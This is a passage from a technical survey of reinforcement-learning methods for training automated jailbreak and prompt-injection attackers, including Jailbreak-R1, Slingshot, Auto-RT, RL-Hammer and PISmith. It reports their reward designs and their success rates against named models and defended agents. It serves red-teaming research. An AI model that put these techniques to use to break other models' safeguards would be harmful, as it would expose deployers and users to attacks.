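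This fits the explanation that successes were too sparse for learning against the original target. But the two curves measure success against different targets, and an attacker succeeds more often against a weakened target even if it hasn't improved. A fairer test would compare the two trained attackers on the same unweakened models, which the paper doesn't do. It also doesn't test whether the order of the targets matters, so training on only one weakened version, or on all three in random order, might work just as well.

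The attacker's success against the eight HarmBench targets shows that what it learned also works beyond the weakened models. None of the eight was a target in its main training, although the researchers built the attacker from one of them, Qwen2.5 7B. Most are also much larger than the 1-billion-parameter training target. Still, knowledge of one target doesn't transfer perfectly to another. When the researchers trained the finished attacker further against Llama 2 7B, its success rose by 3.8% against that model but fell by 4.3% against Llama 3 8B.

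### Later tests of the released attacker

Two features of the original evaluation could have raised the reported success rates. Some of the training requests came from HarmBench, and Guo and colleagues don't report removing the ones they later used for testing, so the attacker may have practiced on some of them. The published code also uses the HarmBench classifier as the training judge, and the same classifier scored the final test. An attacker can learn to exploit a judge's errors, and a test with the same judge would count those errors as successes.

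Another problem is that the paper doesn't state how many tries the attacker had for its main success rates, though it gives a limit of five for its efficiency measure. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the released attacker in *Red-TTT*, counting an attack as successful only if the HarmBench classifier gave a positive result and the response contained no standard refusal phrases. Against Llama 3 8B, the attacker succeeded on 6% of requests with one try and 64.5% with 120. The original paper reported 58.5%, which is much closer to the second figure.

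Hu and colleagues also ran the untrained Qwen model as an attacker, which provides a direct test of whether the three stages helped at all:

| Target | Untrained, 1 try | Jailbreak-R1, 1 try | Untrained, 120 tries | Jailbreak-R1, 120 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% | 64.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.0% | 5.0% | 27.5% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.0% | 15.5% | 49.0% | 75.5% |
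| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.5% | 14.0% | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| Average | 5.5% | 10.1% | 38.1% | 61.4% |

Training nearly doubled the average one-try success rate, although the attacker still failed about nine times in ten. The benefit was clearer with 120 tries, where Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on more requests than the untrained model against every target. On Llama 3 8B, the trained attacker was no better on a single try but succeeded on many more requests over 120 tries, so its successes were spread more widely than the untrained model's. This is an improvement for a developer who wants to find many failures, even if the attacks are less varied than the original score implied.

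Other independent results are also lower than the original ones. With three tries for each request, Xiong and colleagues measured a success rate of 68.7% on HarmBench against Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 87.5% in the original paper. They scored more strictly, counting an answer as harmful only if the classifier was more than 90% confident. Other attacks show similar discrepancies. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its developers couldn't always reproduce published success rates, and suggests that the older targets in the original studies may have been easier to attack.

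Jailbreak-R1's original targets date from 2023 to early 2025, so its success rates against them are weak evidence about current models. Song and colleagues ran it against newer ones, allowing ten tries for each of 159 HarmBench requests. It succeeded on 56% of the requests against GPT-4.1 mini, 32% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11% against Claude Opus 4.6 and none against GPT-5 mini.

One reason may be that Jailbreak-R1 writes a single message and can't adjust it after seeing the target's answer, a limit that Guo and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that safety classifiers can easily detect its attacks, and that training is slow and takes a lot of computing power because several models have to run together to supply the rewards. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, an attacker trained with ordinary GRPO to hold a conversation succeeded on an average of 81% of requests within three tries, compared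 with 51.5% for Jailbreak-R1. But that attacker was trained directly against each target, so the ability to respond to the target's answers explains only part of the difference.

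## Attackers trained with and without prior examples

Jailbreak-R1 succeeded more often when it began with example attacks, but the version without them still succeeded on more than half of the HarmBench requests. Examples may help by teaching the attacker new strategies, but they may also make it more willing to write attacks or better at keeping to the request.

### What an attacker may lack

Developers can easily overlook that the attacker may refuse to attack. It usually starts as an ordinary chat model trained to refuse harmful tasks. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which describes an attacker that plans its conversations with the target, reports that most of the instruction-tuned models tried in the role refused it. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused openly, in an answer that lacked the required format and stopped the program. At other times it used the correct format but never made a real attempt,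 which led to long conversations that didn't test the target. A developer could easily mistake these conversations for evidence that the target is robust.

Refusals also make rewards sparser. If the warm-started attacker in the worked example also refused nine times in ten, only 2% of its groups would provide a signal, down from about 15%. Reinforcement learning can reduce refusals once some willing attempts succeed, because a refusal in the same group then gets a negative advantage, but it can't help an attacker that always refuses.

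An attacker that is willing and knows good strategies may still drift from the request, for instance by asking for something milder that the target will answer. Jailbreak-R1 uses a classifier to prevent this. For GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues score how close the target's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible under the policy being tested, so a milder request gets a low score. They also reject attacks that don't resemble a plausible user conversation.

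### Ways to supply what is missing

Fine-tuning on example attacks can teach the model strategies, make writing attacks its usual response, and show it which request each attack is meant to serve. Because these effects occur at the same time, it is hard to tell how much of a warm start's benefit comes from knowledge of attack strategies.

A prompt can achieve some of what fine-tuning does. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes the task to the attacker as safety testing and prompts it to rewrite a given request. This helps make the attacker willing to write attacks and keep them relevant to the request, but it doesn't supply a strategy. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) adds reference examples and an instruction to choose a strategy before writing.

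Another option is to give the attacker a fixed menu of techniques, so that it only has to learn which one to choose. An attacker that picks at random from ten techniques uses each in a tenth of its tries, whereas the attacker in the worked example used its good strategy once in 10,000 tries. But a technique missing from the menu has a starting probability of zero, and training cannot raise it.

A more capable starting model may start with more strategies and plan better, but size is a poor predictor of how useful it will be. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, refused to act as the attacker. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters to write prompt injections that worked against GPT-5 Nano, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A small model may have been enough because it only had to write a short text to append to an injection,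 rather than invent a whole attack.

### Slingshot: training without example attacks

In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained an attacker called Slingshot without any example attacks. They call this a "cold start", the opposite of what the term means in Jailbreak-R1. The target is an AI agent with access to tools such as email and banking. The attacker has no tools and tries to get the agent to take an action it would normally refuse. An attempt succeeds only if the simulated environment records that the agent took the right action with the right details or leaked a specified piece of information. The main reward therefore doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, and an attack that drifts from its task can't earn it.

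Like Jailbreak-R1, Slingshot started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It trained against a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. Nellessen and Kachman used CISPO, a relative of GRPO, because they expected it to make better use of rare tokens that lead to success. Training took about 156 GPU-hours.

The attacker had no examples, but it had other help. Its prompt contained general advice about choosing a strategy, adapting to replies and avoiding suspicion. In half of its training attempts, the target had no special security instructions. A judge model also gave partial rewards for coherent attempts, even when they failed. A run without these partial rewards still reached 58.5% on the final test, compared with 67.0% for the main run. However, the two runs also differed in how many messages the attacker could send during training.

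The choice of training tasks probably mattered more. Nellessen and Kachman first gave the untrained attacker 100 tries at each of 575 tasks. For training, they chose 70 tasks on which it succeeded 6% to 20% of the time. At those rates, a group of 16 tries has a 63% to 97% chance of containing at least one success, so Slingshot received some reward from the start of training. For testing, they held out 41 harder tasks on which the untrained attacker had succeeded at least once but in no more than 6% of tries.

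The table gives average one-try success rates on these 41 tasks, based on 100 tries at each. The first two columns show the untrained attacker's results with a plain prompt and with the prompt that contained advice.

| Target | Untrained, plain prompt | Untrained, with advice | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (training target) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
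| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Training raised the share of tasks broken within ten tries from 15.0% to 80.4% against the training target. If Slingshot had a 67% chance on every task, ten tries would break nearly all of them. The actual 80.4% means that it broke most tasks reliably, in 1.3 tries on average, and almost never broke the rest. The untrained attacker's successes were spread more evenly across tasks. A 1.7% chance on every task would give about 16% over ten tries, close to the measured 15.0%.

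Nellessen and Kachman's attacker converged on short, command-like messages, although they had expected it to learn persuasion over several messages. Separate training runs produced variants of the same approach. An attacker limited to one message reached a peak success rate of 73.1% during training, compared with 77.4% for one allowed three messages. Without a penalty for gibberish, the attacks grew longer mostly through repetition, so the penalty didn't explain the short messages.

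This narrow approach worked well on some unfamiliar targets and failed on others. Against GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku, Slingshot did worse than the untrained attacker with the same prompt, and GPT-5 Nano refused 99% of attempts, up from 62%.

Strategic advice can also backfire for the untrained attacker. The advice tripled success against the training target but cut it by almost two-thirds against DeepSeek V3.1 and by almost a third against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those two targets also refused less often, so the attacks were less conspicuous. The advice may have shifted the attacks toward disguise and away from eliciting the exact action required.

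### Whether an attacker needs prior knowledge

Slingshot, like Jailbreak-R1-Zero, shows that an attacker can reach a high success rate without example attacks. But its starting model already had some knowledge and, helped by the prompt, succeeded often enough on the training tasks to learn from them. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker doesn't need examples, though it may still need a realistic chance of early success. Examples are one way to provide that chance, and choosing easier tasks is another.

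The convergence on one approach fits Guo and colleagues' view that an attacker without prior knowledge tends to settle on a local optimum. However, Nellessen and Kachman didn't train a version of Slingshot with examples, so their results can't show whether examples would have kept its attacks more varied.

### New behavior or rare behavior made common

Slingshot may have discovered attacks that its starting model couldn't produce, or it may have learned to use attacks that the starting model produced only rarely. Researchers disagree about which reinforcement learning usually does. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

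*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training while varying the number of tries. The trained models did better with one try, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 tries. The starting models also already gave high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that training made existing solutions more frequent but reduced the range of problems the model could solve.

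This can happen when training concentrates success on fewer requests. Suppose one attacker always succeeds on the same 60 of 100 requests, while another has a 5% chance of succeeding on any request on each try. The first attacker does far better with one try per request but far worse with 100.

Several replies describe cases where training did extend the range of problems a model could solve. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for longer on a wide variety of tasks, using a KL penalty and resetting the reference model against which the penalty is measured. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many tries it had.

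Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a model on puzzles in a newly invented programming notation. The starting model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 tries, and training with a yes-or-no reward made no progress. They then tried giving partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and later switched to the yes-or-no reward. For about 450 updates after the switch, fewer than 1% of the programs passed every test, but success then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

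Zhang, Neubig and Yue offer a way to reconcile the two sides in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on familiar problems, but it extended their range only when the training problems were slightly beyond their existing ability. Slingshot's training tasks were similarly difficult but within reach, with success rates of 6% to 20%.

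The same researchers varied how often a model had seen simple problems in an unfamiliar setting. Reinforcement learning extended the model's skills to harder problems in that setting when the simple ones made up 1% of its earlier training data, but not when they made up 0.1% or less. The 1% figure comes from models with 100 million parameters and may not apply to jailbreaks, but it suggests that reinforcement learning can build on a small amount of prior knowledge.

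More recent measurements suggest that ordinary training rarely adds much new ability. Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models on physics and mathematics. Problems that the starting model failed in all eight tries contributed at most 2.1 percentage points to the improvement on any of the four test sets. The rest came from finishing within the length limit and answering correctly more often. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and 3.5% of these successes held up. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), given up to 64 tries per problem, a starting model solved all 29 problems that training appeared to have made solvable.

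Whether a behavior counts as new also depends on how finely one breaks it into steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can combine simple steps the model already knows into solutions it didn't previously produce. An attacker could likewise combine familiar techniques into an unfamiliar attack. Since a language model gives nearly every text some probability, "new" in practice means too rare to find in a feasible number of tries.

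By that standard, Slingshot's test results mostly show that training made rare successes common, because the untrained attacker had already broken every test task at least once in 100 tries. Slingshot may still have found a new way to break the same tasks. Jailbreak-R1 broke more requests than its untrained model even with 120 tries, which doesn't fit the pattern that Yue and colleagues found. Its warm start may be the reason, because Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems it could solve.

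### How examples can confine the search

Fine-tuning on examples can also narrow the attacker's search. The probabilities of its strategies must sum to 1, so making some more likely makes others less likely. Suppose a strategy that isn't in the examples appears once in 1,000 attempts before fine-tuning and once in 100,000 afterward. With groups of 16 attempts, it would go from appearing in about one group in 63 to about one in 6,250. Even if the strategy always worked, training would rarely have a chance to reinforce it. A KL penalty that measures divergence from the fine-tuned attacker makes it even harder to move away from the examples.

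Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found signs of this effect in a model that answers questions by searching documents. They trained one copy to imitate expert searches and another by reinforcement learning, using the same 200 problems. They tested the starting model and both copies on 100 questions in which the second search depends on what the first one finds. With 64 tries for each question, the starting model solved 77, the reinforcement-learning copy 81 and the imitation copy 73. The imitation copy solved three new questions but failed seven that the starting model had solved.

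These differences amount to only a few questions. On questions that needed two independent searches, imitation helped almost as much as reinforcement learning. The starting model solved 82, compared with 85 after imitation and 86 after reinforcement learning. Training on examples may therefore be most limiting when the best next step depends on what has just happened, as it does in a conversation with a target.

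The source of the examples also matters, because developers may already have trained their models to resist public jailbreaks. An attacker that stays close to those jailbreaks may miss weaknesses the developers don't know about. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents searching for better attack algorithms did much worse without a library of earlier methods, but with it they still made most of their progress by recombining and tuning those methods.

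## Auto-RT: rewards from weakened copies of the target

An attacker that starts without examples needs another source of early reward. Nellessen and Kachman got it by choosing tasks on which their attacker already succeeded occasionally. A developer with access to the target's weights can instead make a copy of the target that fails more often. Liu and colleagues built their method, Auto-RT, around such copies.

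Auto-RT divides the attacker's work between two models. The first writes a strategy, which is a general instruction for rephrasing requests, and the second applies it to a particular harmful request. Training changes only the first model. The researchers select the strategies that work best on the training requests and test them on other requests.

### What an attacker learns when every attempt fails

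Developers want attacks that succeed, differ from one another and keep to the request. The simplest way to ask for all three is to add them up:

R = R_success + λ₁ · R_variety + λ₂ · R_topic

The two λs set how much the side rewards count. If the target refuses every attempt, R_success is always 0 and only the side rewards vary. Training then improves variety and relevance, which the attacker can raise by rewording the request without getting any closer to an attack that works.

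Making the side rewards small doesn't solve this under GRPO. Suppose all 16 attempts in a group fail, and eight of them earn 0.02 more for variety than the other eight. The standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are 1 and −1, the same as if eight attempts had succeeded and eight had failed.

The KL penalty can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues compare Auto-RT with a plain reinforcement-learning attacker, trained by PPO on a reward for harmful answers minus a KL penalty. When no answer is harmful, only the penalty varies, so training pulls the attacker back toward its starting model.

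Jailbreak-R1 avoids the problem in its final stage by giving failed attempts nothing, though a group of failures then provides no signal.

### Stopping an attempt early

Auto-RT treats variety and relevance as conditions instead of rewards. It ends an attempt early if the strategy is too similar to earlier ones, or if a language model judges that the rephrased request no longer has the same intent as the original. This also saves computation, because the target doesn't have to answer prompts that the developer would discard anyway.

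The idea comes from research on safe exploration, where an agent such as a robot must learn a task without violating constraints. Such problems usually require special algorithms that maximize reward within those constraints. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) instead ends the episode as soon as the agent violates a constraint. It reports that the best policy is the same in both versions, so an ordinary algorithm can solve the problem.

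With a diversity bonus, an attacker can always increase its reward by being more unusual, even if its attacks succeed somewhat less often. A diversity condition removes this incentive once the attacker meets the threshold, because more variety adds no reward.

Liu and colleagues called this technique "early-terminated exploration" in the version of the paper circulated in early 2025. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, they call it "dynamic strategy pruning" and describe it as cutting off highly redundant paths. Both versions use the same names for the other two components, progressive reward tracking and the first inverse rate.

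### A score of 0, 1 or 2

Early stopping removes unwanted attempts but can't show the attacker what would work. Progressive reward tracking is meant to do that. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the target on harmful data to weaken its safety, then score each attack against both models:

- 0 if neither model gives a harmful answer
- 1 if only the weakened copy does
- 2 if both do

Suppose an attacker's attempts break the original target once in 10,000 tries and the weakened copy once in 20. A group of 16 attempts then has a 56% chance of containing at least one nonzero score, compared with 0.16% if only the original counted. Breaking the original still scores higher, so training favors attacks that work on it over attacks that work only on the copy. If the original never fails, the attacker can score at most 1, for breaking the copy.

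Guo and colleagues chose a different arrangement for Jailbreak-R1, introducing weakened targets one after another, to keep rewards stable and use fewer resources.

Fine-tuning a copy requires the target's weights. When the weights are unavailable, Liu and colleagues weaken the model through examples in its prompt. They tested this on two large open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, by treating their weights as unavailable. Auto-RT's success rate was 14.9% on Llama and 14.5% on Qwen, compared with 5.0% and 4.5% for plain reinforcement learning.

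### Why the extra reward can favor the wrong attack

Reward shaping adds rewards to guide an agent toward a distant goal. A well-known hazard is that the agent can collect these rewards without reaching the goal. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point because part of every lap was in the rewarded direction.

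The slides explain a remedy from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Each state, s, receives a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, the extra rewards along any path add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), because everything in between cancels. A bicycle that circles back loses on one half of the lap what it gained on the other. More generally, if all paths start in the same state and finish in the same end state, they receive the same total, so the extra reward can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless one knows more about the task.

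Potential-based shaping would do little for an attacker trained with GRPO. The state is the request plus the text written so far, and each step adds a token. Every prompt for the same request starts from the same state and ends in the same "finished" state, so all prompts in a group receive the same total shaping reward. GRPO removes that total when it subtracts the group's mean, so a group of failures would still provide no signal.

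PPO could benefit more because it estimates an advantage at each token, so it could learn sooner which beginnings are promising. But this would require a potential function that can identify promising half-written attacks. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the expected future reward under the best policy. An attacker that has had no successes lacks this information.

Auto-RT's extra point depends on the finished attack, so it isn't potential-based and can change which attack is best. Take two hypothetical attacks. Attack A breaks the original in 10% of tries and breaks the copy in the same tries. Attack B breaks the original in only 2% of tries but the copy in 90%. If every prompt that breaks the original also breaks the copy, the average score is the sum of the two rates:

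| Attack | Breaks the original | Breaks the copy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 0.20 |
| B | 2% | 90% | 0.92 |

Training would favor B, although A is five times as effective against the model the developer wants to test. For A to rank higher, success against the original model would have to add more than 10 points instead of 1. A larger weight would not necessarily weaken the early signal under GRPO, because when one attempt scores 1 and the rest of its group score 0, its advantage is the same whatever a full success would have earned.

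### When a copy is too weak

The risk grows as the copy becomes less like the target. Fine-tuning on harmful data removes safety training, but too much also damages the model's general ability to write. The scale of 0, 1 and 2 has no score for a prompt that breaks the target but not the copy. If the target fails on prompts that the copy resists, or if the copy fails more or less at random, success against the copy is weak evidence of success against the target.

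Liu and colleagues detect this with the first inverse rate. They treat a sudden rise in the rate as a sign that the harmful data has disrupted the copy's ability to generate text and made its safety behavior inconsistent. They therefore weaken the target in steps and keep the last copy before the rise.

To test the rule, the researchers made six progressively weaker copies of each of six targets, then trained attackers with each copy. The best attacks on the original target came from training with the copy that the rule selected. Even weaker copies failed more often, but attackers trained on them were no better. This is consistent with the extra rewards coming from weaknesses that the target doesn't share. The rule lets a developer choose a copy without training an attacker on every candidate.

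### Results on 16 targets

The figures below, from the early 2025 version of the paper, are success rates on the test requests for plain reinforcement learning, each technique alone, and the full method. The classifier Llama Guard 2 judged whether each attack succeeded. R2D2 is a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to resist attacks.

| Target | Plain | Early stopping only | Weakened-copy reward only | Auto-RT |
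|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 32.0% | 36.5% | 40.5% | 56.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | 17.8% | 22.9% | 35.2% | 55.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.5% | 0.6% | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.1% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6% | 15.0% | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.2% | 48.1% | 47.0% | 52.7% |
| Yi 6B | 33.8% | 36.0% | 42.3% | 52.5% |
| Yi 9B | 39.8% | 49.2% | 44.0% | 49.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.2% | 7.4% | 25.3% | 48.2% |
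| Gemma 2 9B | 44.9% | 44.8% | 44.7% | 44.8% |
| R2D2 | 8.6% | 9.1% | 9.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 17.5% | 22.6% | 32.6% | 51.3% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 32.6% | 41.0% | 40.2% | 49.9% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 17.8% | 19.6% | 28.3% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 20.4% | 22.3% | 30.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.7% | 17.2% | 16.5% | 17.2% |

In these figures, Auto-RT raises the average success rate from 21.75% with plain reinforcement learning to 38.38%, a gain of 16.63 percentage points. The largest gain was 42 points, on Gemma 2 2B. The conference abstract instead gives the improvement as "up to 16.63%".

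The benefit of the weakened copy is clearest with Llama 2 7B. Plain reinforcement learning almost never succeeded against this model, and early stopping alone hardly helped. Rewards from the copy raised the success rate to 8.2%, and combining them with early stopping raised it to 13.5%.

On Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the success rates of all four versions were within half a percentage point of each other. Sparse rewards can't have been the main obstacle on Gemma 2 9B, because plain reinforcement learning already succeeded 45% of the time. The result on Llama 3 8B is harder to explain. Two versions reached exactly 15.00%, which suggests a ceiling, perhaps because many strategies work on the same fixed set of requests and none work on the rest.

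The Gemma results are also odd. Plain reinforcement learning did seven times better against the larger of the two models, yet Auto-RT reached similar rates on both. The plain attacker may have found a good strategy in one run and missed it in the other. The tables give a single figure for each target and method, without the spread over repeated runs, so this explanation can't be ruled out.

Liu and colleagues describe Auto-RT as the most successful method across their targets, except on R2D2. Sampling strategies from an untrained model, with earlier strategies as examples, broke R2D2 27.2% of the time, more than twice Auto-RT's rate. An attacker trained by imitation also beat Auto-RT on Mistral 7B, with a success rate of 54.9%.

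### More success, less variety

The researchers also measured how much the strategies resembled one another by averaging the cosine similarity of their embeddings. They compared only the strategies, not complete attacks, so an attacker doesn't look more varied just because the requests cover many subjects.

A further test asked whether an attacker could keep finding weaknesses. The researchers defended the target against the strategies from a first round of attacks, then attacked it again. Averaged over the 16 targets, the results were:

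| Version | Success | Similarity of strategies | Success after the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 21.8% | 0.57 | 16.0% |
| Early stopping only | 24.7% | 0.52 | 38.3% |
| Weakened-copy reward only | 29.2% | 0.61 | 38.3% |
| Auto-RT | 38.4% | 0.52 | 38.2% |

Liu and colleagues write that early stopping and the weakened-copy reward both improve success and variety. Their figures support this for early stopping, but the weakened-copy reward on its own made strategies more alike on 11 of the 16 targets, while raising success on all 11. On Qwen2.5 3B, for example, success rose from 20% to 31% and similarity from 0.58 to 0.70. More frequent rewards reinforce whatever has worked so far more often, so making rewards less sparse can speed up mode collapse.

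Early stopping gives no reward for repetition, which discourages the attacker from relying on one strategy. The two techniques together raised average success by 16.6 points, compared with 2.9 and 7.4 points separately. The combination probably works better because the weakened copy supplies rewards while early stopping prevents the attacker from earning them all with one strategy.

The second round of attacks is harder to interpret. The paper concludes from it that the weakened-copy reward is crucial for finding new strategies after a defense, but early stopping alone did just as well. Some attackers also succeeded much more often after the defense than before it; with early stopping alone, for example, the success rate against Gemma 2 2B rose from 7% to 48%. A working defense shouldn't make a target easier to break, so the second search may have found a strategy that the first one missed,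 or the defense may have weakened the target in some other way.

Still, Auto-RT differs greatly from methods that depend on human-written attacks. AutoDAN, which improves handwritten prompts by repeatedly varying them and selecting among the results, succeeded on average 55.2% of the time in the first round but only 17.9% in the second, while Auto-RT's rate barely changed. The second-round rate matters more to a developer who will repair each weakness as it turns up.

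### Learning by imitation instead

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker without reinforcement learning. They sampled strategies from a model, kept the successful ones, fine-tuned the model on about 3,000 examples and then sampled many more strategies from the fine-tuned model. This imitation method resembles a supervised warm start with no reinforcement learning afterward, except that the examples come from the attacker's own successes.

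Imitation had a higher success rate than plain reinforcement learning on seven of the 12 targets outside the Vicuna and Llama 2 families. On Qwen2.5 3B, it reached 38.3%, compared with 20.4% for reinforcement learning. Its average over the 12 was slightly lower, at 23.8% against 24.6%, mainly because it reached only 6.6% on Gemma 2 9B, where reinforcement learning reached 44.9%. Imitation can make existing successes more frequent, but it has little to copy if sampling hasn't already found a good strategy.

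Imitation produced the least varied strategies of any method on all 12 targets, with similarities between 0.82 and 0.94, compared with 0.50 to 0.64 for plain reinforcement learning. Training repeatedly on successes is therefore enough to cause mode collapse without reinforcement learning, especially when the successes come from a narrow sample. On the two large models, however, strategies sampled without any training were more alike than those from imitation.

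Imitation's narrowness mattered once the researchers added defenses to the targets. Its average success rate on the 12 targets fell from 23.8% to 7.0%, while plain reinforcement learning's fell from 24.6% to 17.7%. On Mistral 7B, where imitation had beaten every other method, its success rate fell from 54.9% to 9.8%, while Auto-RT's fell from 52.7% to 48.7%.

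## Robust targets on which no early attack succeeds

Auto-RT gets its early rewards from a weakened copy of the target, and making that copy normally requires the target's weights. Testers of commercial models rarely have those weights, and some of these models now resist nearly all of an untrained attacker's attempts. In the extreme case, a zero-reward start, no early attempt succeeds, so reinforcement learning has no reward to learn from.

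Within a year, attackers in prompt injection studies went from earning sparse rewards to earning none. In the three clearest examples, an attempt normally earns 1 if the target carries out the injected instruction and 0 otherwise.

### Training on an easy and a hard target together

In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) first tried plain GRPO. The attack success rate rose to about 60% against Llama 3.1 8B, but even after long training it stayed near zero against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of the same model trained to ignore injected instructions.

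Training on the easy model first didn't solve the problem, because the attacker specialized in that model's weaknesses and earned almost nothing when training moved to a robust target. Partway through training on the easy model, however, some of its attacks did work on the robust one. Wen and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against both models from the start, a method they call RL-Hammer. An attack earns 1 if it breaks both targets, α if it breaks only the robust one, 1 − α if it breaks only the easy one, and 0 if it breaks neither. Auto-RT similarly gives an extra point for breaking a weakened copy of the target, but RL-Hammer's easy target can be an unrelated model.

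The easy target provides a signal only until the attacker learns to break it every time. Suppose the attacker has reached that point and α is 0.5. If one of eight attempts also breaks the hard target, it gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.5, so its advantage is √7, or about 2.65. If none does, all eight get 0.5 and every advantage is zero. Learning then resumes only if an attempt breaks the hard target by chance.

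With GPT-4o as the hard target, an attacker trained on Llama alone succeeded on 0% of the InjecAgent test goals with one try each, while an attacker trained on both models succeeded on 98%. InjecAgent is a simple benchmark in which the target has only two tools. On the more realistic AgentDojo, RL-Hammer's success rate against GPT-4o was 51%. Even when the researchers gave GPT-4o the same instructions openly, as a user would, it completed only 63% of them.

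Wen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, because even a small one clearly lowered the attacker's rewards. But they separately compared joint training with training against the hard target alone, where the reward stayed close to zero throughout.

The method needs many queries. With 310 training goals, eight tries at each and 40 passes through the list, the attacker writes 99,200 attacks, and two targets answer each one. Wen and colleagues list this as a limitation and add that a provider might notice the queries and block them.

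### Exploring longer and learning more from rare successes

Adding a second target doubles the queries, and attacks that work on it may not work on the first. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) instead changed the training algorithm. They argue that plain GRPO fails in two ways when successes are rare. The attacker overfits to the few prompts that worked, so its entropy collapses before it finds a broadly effective strategy. If it does keep exploring, failures outweigh successes in each update.

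For the first problem, PISmith replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy. The penalty already contains an entropy term, since

KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π, π₀) − H(π)

where H(π) is the attacker's entropy and H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy between the attacker and its starting model. Lowering the penalty raises entropy, but it also pulls the attacker back toward a model that knows little about attacks. PISmith keeps only the entropy term. The bonus is largest when successes are rarest, and it switches off above a set level of entropy so that the attacks don't turn into random text.

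For the second problem, PISmith multiplies the advantage of rare successes. If one of 15 tries succeeds, plain GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.74, and the advantages of the 14 failures sum to −3.74. With the paper's settings, PISmith raises the success's advantage to about 16.7 and leaves those of the failures unchanged.

The researchers removed each change in turn to separate their effects. The table shows average one-try success rates against Meta-SecAlign-8B on 13 benchmarks. The attackers trained on 100 examples from only one of these benchmarks.

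| Attacker | Success with one try |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 5% |
| PISmith without the entropy bonus | 9% |
| PISmith without the larger advantages | 57% |
| Full PISmith | 87% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% |

The entropy bonus mattered more than the larger advantages, which did little without it, presumably because an attacker that has stopped exploring produces few successes to amplify. The prompt for all these attackers also suggested a general approach, so none of them had to find a strategy entirely by itself.

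PISmith used 15,000 training queries in this comparison and RL-Hammer about 30,000. RL-Hammer's original set-up used roughly 198,000, so the table may understate what RL-Hammer can do. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that both methods succeeded more often against nearly every defense when trained on their published schedules instead of a smaller matched budget.

PISmith also did better than RL-Hammer in an independent test. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured success rates during training of 69% for PISmith and 33% for RL-Hammer against a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. But the model resisted new attacks less well after training on PISmith's attacks than on RL-Hammer's. *PIPETTE* attributes this partly to mode collapse.

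### Why discarding failed groups doesn't help

Another idea is to replace groups that provide no signal. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training reasoning models, drops every group in which all answers are right or all are wrong. It samples new groups until it has a full batch of useful ones, then updates the model. This suits mathematics, where more and more problems become too easy during training. Adding this step to DAPO's other techniques raised the score on a competition benchmark from 42% to 50%.

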